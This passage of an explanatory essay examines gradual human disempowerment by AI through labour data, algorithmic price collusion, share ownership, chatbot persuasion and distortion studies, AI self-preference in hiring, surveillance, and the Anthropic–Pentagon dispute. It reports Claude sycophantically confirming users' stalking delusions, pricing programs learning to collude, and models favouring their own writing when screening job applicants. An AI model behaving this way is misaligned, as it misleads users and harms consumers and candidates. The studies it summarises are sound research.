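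Most of this decline happened before modern AI. The business labour share peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). So workers had lost at least 9 of the 13.5 percentage points years before ChatGPT appeared. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the decline to 2001, according to *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026). Economists disagree about how much of it reflects automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income (International Business Times, *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output*, 2026).

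AI may have contributed to the latest fall in workers' share of income, but if it were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but it grew by 2.4% over the whole year, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco argues the recent gains predate AI.

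Consumer spending is about 70% of output, well above the labour share, partly because people also spend profits, pensions and benefits. But total spending is a poor measure of how many people have influence as consumers. Moody's Analytics estimated that the highest-earning tenth of American households accounted for almost half of consumer spending in mid-2025. Companies could keep serving human customers while giving less and less attention to most of them.

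US jobs data for November 2026 were mixed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4% (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

Companies blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, or 28%, and for 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). The eleven-month figure was up 160% on the same period of 2025. The numbers come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose own report shows that total announced cuts fell by 41% over the same period (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). American employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month, so the AI total for eleven months is less than a tenth of one ordinary month's layoffs.

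These announcements are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI rather than admit that its sales are falling, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) questions whether labour data support such explanations. But the count also misses companies that stop hiring without announcing it. In November, consumer-goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI. Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Goldman Sachs estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

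### Whether young workers are losing out first

If companies use AI to avoid hiring, beginners should be affected first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this with payroll records covering millions of American workers. From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, fell 13% relative to employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

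Because the researchers compared workers within the same company, a bad year for that company can't explain the result. But interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms stopped hiring after expanding too fast during the pandemic. These changes could have hurt young programmers more than older ones even within a single firm.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern in data from CVs and job advertisements. Companies that adopted generative AI employed fewer junior staff relative to other companies, mainly because they hired fewer. However, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found almost no effect on pay or hours in exposed occupations in Denmark.

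An effect on young Americans is plausible, but these studies cover AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026. They also don't show that junior workers have become permanently unnecessary. A company that hires no junior workers will eventually run out of experienced staff, unless AI can replace the experienced staff too.

### Which decisions are passing to AI

People could keep their jobs and still lose control of what companies do. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) reports on an MIT study of more than 20 companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Where these companies used generative AI, workers increasingly supervised tasks they had once done themselves. For example, some customer service staff now oversee a chatbot's conversations with customers.

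This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that more jobs will consist of checking AI. Armstrong and Shah found that employers had a lot of freedom in how they used AI, and that successful projects often relied on advice from people who knew the work. But they studied early experiments at large companies. Supervising AI can also mean anything from skilled troubleshooting to tedious checking. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi see familiar dangers in supervising AI agents, including rubber-stamping and lost skills, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).

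Consumers have also begun to delegate to AI assistants. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* begins its account of gradual disempowerment with new assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Dots can browse, send email and buy things through accounts that the user connects. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened it to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). In October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts in six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Neither fact shows how many purchases the assistants choose.

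An AI shopping assistant could increase or reduce a person's control. Someone who wants to avoid coffee from growers who mistreat their workers could ask an assistant to check every brand, which few people have time to do. But someone who asks only for "good coffee" lets the assistant decide what counts as good, and the assistant's maker may earn money from sellers. Official statistics would record both purchases as consumer spending, so they can't show whether people are still making the choices.

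### Pricing programs that learn to collude

Companies that let programs set their prices can harm consumers without anyone deciding to. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $500 a day when they compete and $800 when both charge high prices. A station that undercuts its rival for a day earns $1,000, which is $200 more than if it had kept its price high. But if the rival responds with a week of low prices, the station earns $300 a day less than it would have, a loss of $2,100. Human managers who agreed not to undercut each other would be breaking the law, but two programs might learn the same strategy by trial and error.

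In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, with no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate. The programs learned to charge more than competitive prices and to punish price cuts with a temporary price war. They needed a huge number of rounds to learn this, which makes it less clear that they would learn it in a real market.

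Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found signs of the same behaviour at German petrol stations. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both appeared to have adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how prices moved. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models also settled on high prices in simulations. Dou, Goldstein and Ji showed that trading programs can learn to collude in simulated financial markets.

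Each program does what its owner wants, yet customers pay more. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI can pursue existing incentives more effectively at people's expense. But the extra money goes to the companies' human owners, so this is better evidence that AI can shift power from some people to others than that everyone could lose power.

### Who owns the AI companies

If wages disappear, people's income will depend heavily on what they own. About 58% of American families owned shares in 2022, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve. Many of them therefore own a small piece of large AI companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet. But the wealthiest 10% of households own roughly 90% of all shares by value.

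Duvenaud's objection that most people couldn't legally invest in the leading AI companies stopped applying to Anthropic when it listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy a share, and index funds may buy them for people without their thinking about it. The share price closed at a record high at the start of December, according to a headline beside 每日经济新闻's *美国11月挑战者企业裁员人数为7.5321万人* (2026).

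The listing helps people less if they have little to invest. At a return of 5% a year, someone would need $1.2 million in shares to replace a $60,000 wage. Even at 18%, they would need about $333,000. The median American family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, including its home. Ordinary investors also missed the growth before the listing, which is the problem Beren described with buying into a technological revolution.

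Owning shares gives people a claim on profits but not necessarily much control. In 2023, Anthropic set up a trust with the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company, and the trust is meant to protect its public mission from pressure for profit. This arrangement also shows that ownership and control of a company can be largely separate, even when humans hold both.

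### What would settle the question

A falling labour share can't settle the question, because it was falling before AI. The following observations would be more informative.

| What to watch | Evidence that people are still needed | Evidence that AI is replacing them |
|---|---|---|
| Pay after AI masters an occupation's last tasks | Workers move to other jobs at similar pay | Pay falls and does not recover, in one occupation after another |
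| Output per hour | Growth stays near 2% a year | Growth rises far above 2% while typical pay stagnates or falls |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Hiring recovers when interest rates fall | Hiring keeps falling, and older workers start to lose jobs too |
| Household income | Most families still live mainly on wages or on wealth of their own | Most families depend on payments that a government or company could stop |

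To test whether spending still depends on people's preferences, researchers could have people choose some of their own purchases and let an AI assistant choose others, then compare the results. If people often rejected the assistant's choices when they saw the alternatives, but accepted them when they didn't look, they would still be supplying the money, but their preferences would not fully determine what it bought. Researchers could also track how much companies sell to other companies' AI systems for purposes that never lead to a product for a person. In Critch's Production Web scenario, these sales would rise long before anyone ran short of food or water.

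## Whether AI is changing what people believe and value

People who make every purchase themselves may still have learned from an AI what to want. Kulveit and colleagues worry that ideas could one day spread between machines without passing through people, while Davidson expects people's money to keep culture under human control. Nobody can test either forecast yet, but researchers have studied how chatbots affect their users, how large an audience AI-made work attracts, and what AI systems tend to choose when the decision is left to them.

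### Conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain of Anthropic, with Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, studied individual users. They used Claude to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025 for three kinds of distortion. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could distort their beliefs by persuading them that the forest is scrubland. It could distort their value judgement by pressing them to rank jobs above wildlife when they don't really think so. Or it could distort their action by writing a public comment for them that doesn't express their view.

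Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use.

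In the severe cases, Claude usually agreed with something the user already believed. For example, it emphatically agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and those users built more elaborate theories on each confirmation. Other users asked Claude to write all their romantic messages and sent them word for word.

A conversation can have the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions without doing so, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as users who acted on a false belief or regretted a message Claude had written ("it wasn't me"). They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, signs of distorted actions in 0.018%, and no signs of distorted value judgements. They consider these figures a lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

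The figures could also be too high. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often. Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate could greatly inflate their share. If Claude wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

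The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than average. They also approved more often when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, but less often when they had acted on Claude's advice in a way they regretted. This casts some doubt on Davidson's expectation that people will see which uses of AI are harmful and copy those who are flourishing, because people who have been misled may not know it.

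In this sample, the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers don't know why. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people may have left ratings about them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

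One person's dependence on AI is different from a society's loss of influence. Someone who can't send a text message without Claude can still vote and perhaps earn a wage. A society could lose its influence even if every chatbot told the truth, because employers and governments had stopped needing people. The two are connected mainly because there are so few chatbots. If a million voters take bad advice from the same model, their mistakes will add up, whereas many would cancel out if each voter had asked a different friend. A study that rates conversations one at a time can't detect this cumulative effect.

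### How far AI can move opinions

Deliberate persuasion is easier to measure. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up with some of them a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

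Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked better. The researchers estimated that a model trained and instructed for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. But about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. They also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so the largest companies may not be the only ones with this ability.

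Chatbots had smaller effects on the choice of a president. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation. Vargiu and Nai note that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because someone whose support for Harris rises from 20 to 23 will probably still vote for Trump.

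AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. A campaign might therefore gain more from using AI to mobilise its supporters than to persuade its opponents.

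All these participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the British ones were paid. Those in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside a study, people may rarely choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with an AI. They may also resist an AI they distrust, as happened in the experiment in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics.

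Both sides in an election can use the same technology, so some of its effects might cancel out. The greater danger is that one group controls the assistant everybody uses. But that group would have chosen the message, so this would concentrate power in human hands.

A drift in opinion that nobody chose would be closer to gradual disempowerment. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that when language models "improved" people's posts on contested topics, one model made the posts more favourable to the position under discussion, such as feminism, on every topic except atheism. Other models behaved similarly. The models expressed a positive opinion of atheism but tended to shift people's posts against it, so a model's stated views are a poor guide to its edits. The experiment measured changes in the posts, not in their writers' beliefs. Still, people judge what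 others think partly by what they read, and posts edited this way would slightly misrepresent what their writers meant.

### More songs than listeners

AI's share of what is produced can be very different from its share of what people choose. The French streaming service Deezer received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026). The figure rose to nearly 30,000 by August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025) and nearly 90,000 by October 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). Yet these tracks accounted for 1% to 3% of listening, the same range as in April, when they made up 44% of uploads.

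Even that overstates their human audience. Up to 85% of the streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because someone had set up bots to play the songs in order to collect royalties. If AI tracks had 2% of all streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, real people listening to AI tracks would account for 0.3% of all streams. A bot playing a song that no person composed is a small example of culture without a human audience. But people still ran these schemes for money, and Deezer withholds royalties when it detects fraudulent streams.

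The low figure doesn't prove that listeners reject AI music, because Deezer keeps it out of recommendations and curated playlists. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the low consumption to the company's measures. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, but 97% of participants couldn't tell it from human music in a blind test. Deezer (2026) reports that 43% of users who switch to it from other services already have AI tracks in their playlists. On Spotify, AI-generated bands have drawn millions of streams from listeners who weren't told how the music was made.

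Many people object to AI music in principle but can't recognise it when they hear it. Their preference limits its spread only if companies label the songs. Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from search results by the end of 2026, but another service could decide it makes more money by leaving AI songs unlabelled.

### What AI systems choose

AI assistants that shop, screen job applications or recommend reading help decide what spreads. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour machine-written text. They took 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with one description written by a person and others by models, and asked five models to choose between the human and machine versions. The table shows how often people and models chose the descriptions written by GPT-4.

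| Item | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, and the models are now old. It is also unclear what the models were responding to. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) suggests that they may not have recognised the text as AI-written. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the data and again found a preference for machine-written text, but did not detect models favouring their own writing over that of other models. The data would probably have revealed a preference of five percentage points for a model's own writing, though not a much smaller one.

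Studies of hiring have found that models sometimes favour their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested this with 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common. Models preferred their own versions to equivalent human ones 67% to 82% of the time, according to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026).

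Pagan and colleagues had eleven newer models write 5,500 cover letters and nine of those models score them on a ten-point scale. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most popular model's letters scored 0.45 points above average. The largest advantage for any model fell to 0.12 points when the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV. Even then, in the worst pairing of models, about two of every 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of which AI had written their letter.

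In a simple model, AI's taste could override people's even while people still make almost three-quarters of the choices. Suppose sellers copy whichever product description wins more sales, so machine-written descriptions spread if they beat human-written ones more than half the time. They win 36% of the time when people choose and 89% when AI assistants choose, so they would die out if people made all the choices. If AI assistants make a fraction *s* of the choices, machine-written descriptions win 0.36(1 − *s*) + 0.89*s* of the time, which passes one half when *s* is about 26%.

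That threshold depends on the opinions of a few research assistants. If people chose the machine-written version 45% of the time, the threshold would fall to about 11%. Buyers could also raise it by telling their AI assistants to ignore the sales pitch and compare the products. For papers and films, people preferred GPT-4's descriptions, so those would spread even without AI assistants.

### Words that pass from machines to people

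ChatGPT's early versions used certain words, such as "delve", unusually often, which lets researchers trace its influence on speech. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation. It compared each word's frequency with that of words that had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in science and technology podcasts about 44% more often than expected. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common.

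They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When the participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. People pick up words from other people in much the same way, but hundreds of millions of people now talk to the same few chatbots.

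*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds that unscripted speech has moved "moderately and selectively" towards AI's vocabulary, but it is more cautious about the cause, since AI may have amplified words that were already becoming popular. The comparison by Yakura and colleagues partly addresses this objection because it accounts for each word's earlier trend.

By the end of the podcast data, the use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts had fallen to 15% below the expected level. The decline began around when a newer model became free to use and people started mocking the word as a sign of AI writing. Less conspicuous words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common. People seem able to reject an influence once they notice it, which is some evidence that human taste still matters, but changes in vocabulary are very different from changes in values.

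If writing became more uniform, people would have fewer alternatives to choose from, which would be more serious than the spread of a few fashionable words. *Who's in Charge?* reports that Padmakumar and He, and separately Anderson and colleagues, found that people who used AI assistance produced more similar work. Pagan and colleagues report that Awasthi and colleagues found the same tendency in the structure of job applications. None of these studies shows that people's ideas are converging outside the tasks they do with AI.

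### Whether people still decide what spreads

In the cases measured so far, what people want still limits what spreads, but this limit is weakest where people can't see AI's part in what they read or hear. The persuasion experiments followed people for a month at most, so they can't show whether AI changes people's values in the long term. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning volunteers to different AI assistants for a year and measuring whether their views on work, family or religion moved towards those their assistant expressed.

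Even a large shift would show only that AI can shape demand, as advertising and television already do. To show that demand no longer mattered, researchers would need to find culture that kept spreading after people had turned against it. A streaming service could label its AI songs and recommend them to a random group of listeners. If those listeners skipped the songs, but AI music kept gaining revenue and prominence across the service, something other than human taste would be sustaining it. Researchers could also follow claims that people have stopped believing, and check whether AI systems keep repeating them to one another and acting on them. If so, this would be the first clear case of an idea that no longer needed people to sustain it. The word "delve" is not such a case, because it faded from speech as newer models used it less and people grew tired of it.

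## Whether governments still need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues think governments' need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials may do more than elections to make states serve their citizens. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that European rulers had to share power to get the money and men they needed for war. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments needed educated workers and gave way to democracy about two generations later.

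History also offers counterexamples. American slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved, and took their labour by force. Swiss women worked and paid taxes for generations before they could vote in national elections in 1971. Schools are ambiguous evidence. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that European and Latin American governments expanded primary schooling after civil wars, and argued that they did so to teach obedience. But many governments also pay for the lifelong care of people who will never work or fight. Being needed is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good treatment. Dependence could still improve treatment on average, and researchers have tested parts of that claim.

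### Taxes and oil money

A ruler who needs taxes has to bargain with people who could hide their income or refuse to pay. English kings summoned parliaments largely to raise money for wars, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the Crown from taxing without Parliament's consent. A rentier state, which gets much of its income from sources such as oil rather than taxes, can skip this bargain. Its citizens have less reason to demand a say, and it can spend its oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

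An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo supports the first half of this account. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), the economist Jonathan Weigel studied a city where property tax collectors visited randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Only 11.6% of owners in those neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. But residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work, an increase of 31%. Being asked to pay apparently made people want a say in government, though the experiment doesn't show that the government listened to them.

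The evidence on oil is more contested. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, even after he accounted for income, religion and how democratic they had been before. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil states tax little and spend generously, they can afford more repression, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of work and education that encourage political demands.

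Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that countries with oil may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil. So in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew, and in some of their tests countries became more democratic.

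Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries, mainly in the 1970s. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy after about 1980. In a 2015 review, Ross concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Although he had taken a side in the debate he was reviewing, this claim is narrower than his original one and fits both sets of results fairly well. It gives little reason to think that oil destroys established democracies.

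The comparison between oil income and AI income is weaker still. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, and in most oil-rich autocracies the state owns it. AI profits go to private companies that can move some of their business abroad, so a government has to tax them and may have to court them. Ireland gives an idea of what this could look like. Corporation tax supplied more than a quarter of its tax revenue in 2023, and ten companies paid about half of that corporation tax. When the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, the Irish government fought the order in court alongside the company, and lost in 2024. Ireland is still a democracy, but its government had a strong reason to keep a few large taxpayers happy.

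AI income would also go to different places than oil income. Much of it would probably go to the United States, an old and rich democracy, where the evidence from oil gives less cause for alarm. It would also go to China, where an authoritarian government might use it to stay in power longer. But the comparison with oil understates the risk from AI, because even the richest oil state still needs human police, soldiers and officials.

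### Whether surveillance can replace consent

The best-known evidence that AI helps governments control their people comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They combined records of almost 3 million Chinese government purchases with news-based data on more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area.

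Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether police purchases of facial recognition cameras discouraged protest. Comparing the number of protests would have been misleading, because the places that bought the most cameras were often those with the most unrest. People are more likely to protest on a fine day, so the researchers compared how much fine weather increased unrest in different areas. They found that it increased unrest less in areas that had bought more of the technology. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose fine weather normally raises the number of protests in an area from four a month to six, but only from four to five where the police have facial recognition. The technology has then probably discouraged some protesters.

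In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies also produced about 49% more software than before, including products for private customers. An autocracy could therefore strengthen its AI industry by spying on its people, and then use the industry's better products to spy on them more.

The study has some weaknesses. Areas that buy cameras may also hire more police, which would make the cameras look more effective than they are. News reports miss many protests, particularly where reporting them is dangerous. The reduction the study found was also only partial. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite one of the world's largest surveillance systems, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The virus was already spreading out of control, so the protests may not have been decisive.

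AI could also mislead the governments that rely on it, as *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues. Autocrats already struggle to find out what people think, because citizens are afraid to tell them and officials hide bad news. An AI trained on what people dare to say will have the same blind spots. If residents of a poor district are too frightened to complain, for example, the system may report that they are content, and the government will send no help. Democracies have their own problems with AI, but elections and a free press give their leaders a better chance of discovering such a mistake.

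This is a good reason to doubt that AI will make autocracies well governed, but a weaker reason to expect their people to keep any power over their governments. Police can break up a crowd without knowing what people think. They need to know where people are, and cameras are good at showing that. Farrell, Newman and Wallace also warn that a deluded dictator may be more dangerous.

### Soldiers and suppliers who refuse

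On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, East Germany. The authorities had assembled police and soldiers, but nobody gave the order to shoot, and the government fell within weeks. In Beijing that spring, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced and imprisoned him, and other units killed hundreds of people or more. A government that expects many people to refuse may not give the order at all, though one person's refusal may achieve little.

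People who carry out orders can also expose them. Suppose each person who learns of an illegal order has a 10% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that at least one of them talks is over 99% (1 − 0.9^50) if the operation needs 50 people, but 27% (1 − 0.9^3) if it needs three people and a lot of software. These figures assume that people decide independently, when in reality they influence one another. A leader could also pick three especially loyal people, which would make the smaller group even safer for the leader.

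If software takes over this work, the company that supplies it might refuse instead. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

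The company's chief executive explained why in February 2026, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that the law hadn't caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight these weapons couldn't be trusted to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, though he did not oppose them in principle.

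The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide how the military uses AI than about what those uses should be.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United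 States Department of War*.

Two courts have since reached different conclusions, partly because they were considering different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although the department was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the department's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" during the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

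In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

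Supporters of the government have a serious argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, said a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI). Anthropic is unelected, and it was refusing uses that might have been legal, whereas soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that are clearly illegal. The usual democratic remedy for an outdated law is for Congress to change it, but Congress may act slowly. Until it does, "any lawful use" could include things most voters would oppose if they knew about them.

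The company's refusal was a fairly weak check on the state. Lin noted in the order that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract with the military and couldn't see how the military was using Claude. The appeals court pointed out that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, though Lin traced one incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the use of the ordinary commercial version. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. By September, the department expected to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Replacing an army would take a government much longer than the roughly seven months needed to replace this supplier.

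### What governments have promised about military AI

After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's account contained a broader promise to keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By contrast, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement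 in their written accounts of the meeting.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require the military to design autonomous weapons so that people can supervise them, intervene and take manual control. It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. But the committee urged the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival bills.

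Other countries would find it hard to check whether anyone was keeping such promises. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem with a nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile but not another that looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, but no comparable measurement reveals what an AI system will do. A drone's owner could also change its software after an inspection.

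A rule that humans must be involved in military decisions might do little for citizens, even if everyone followed it. One loyal officer approving targets for a thousand drones would satisfy it. Such rules could prevent an AI from starting a war by mistake, which would be valuable in itself. But they would preserve the older check on governments only if they also required many people to take part, each with a real chance to refuse.

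### Software that drafts rules and reviews contracts

Officials are also a check on governments, because they can question, delay or report instructions. Some governments have begun to give parts of their work to AI.

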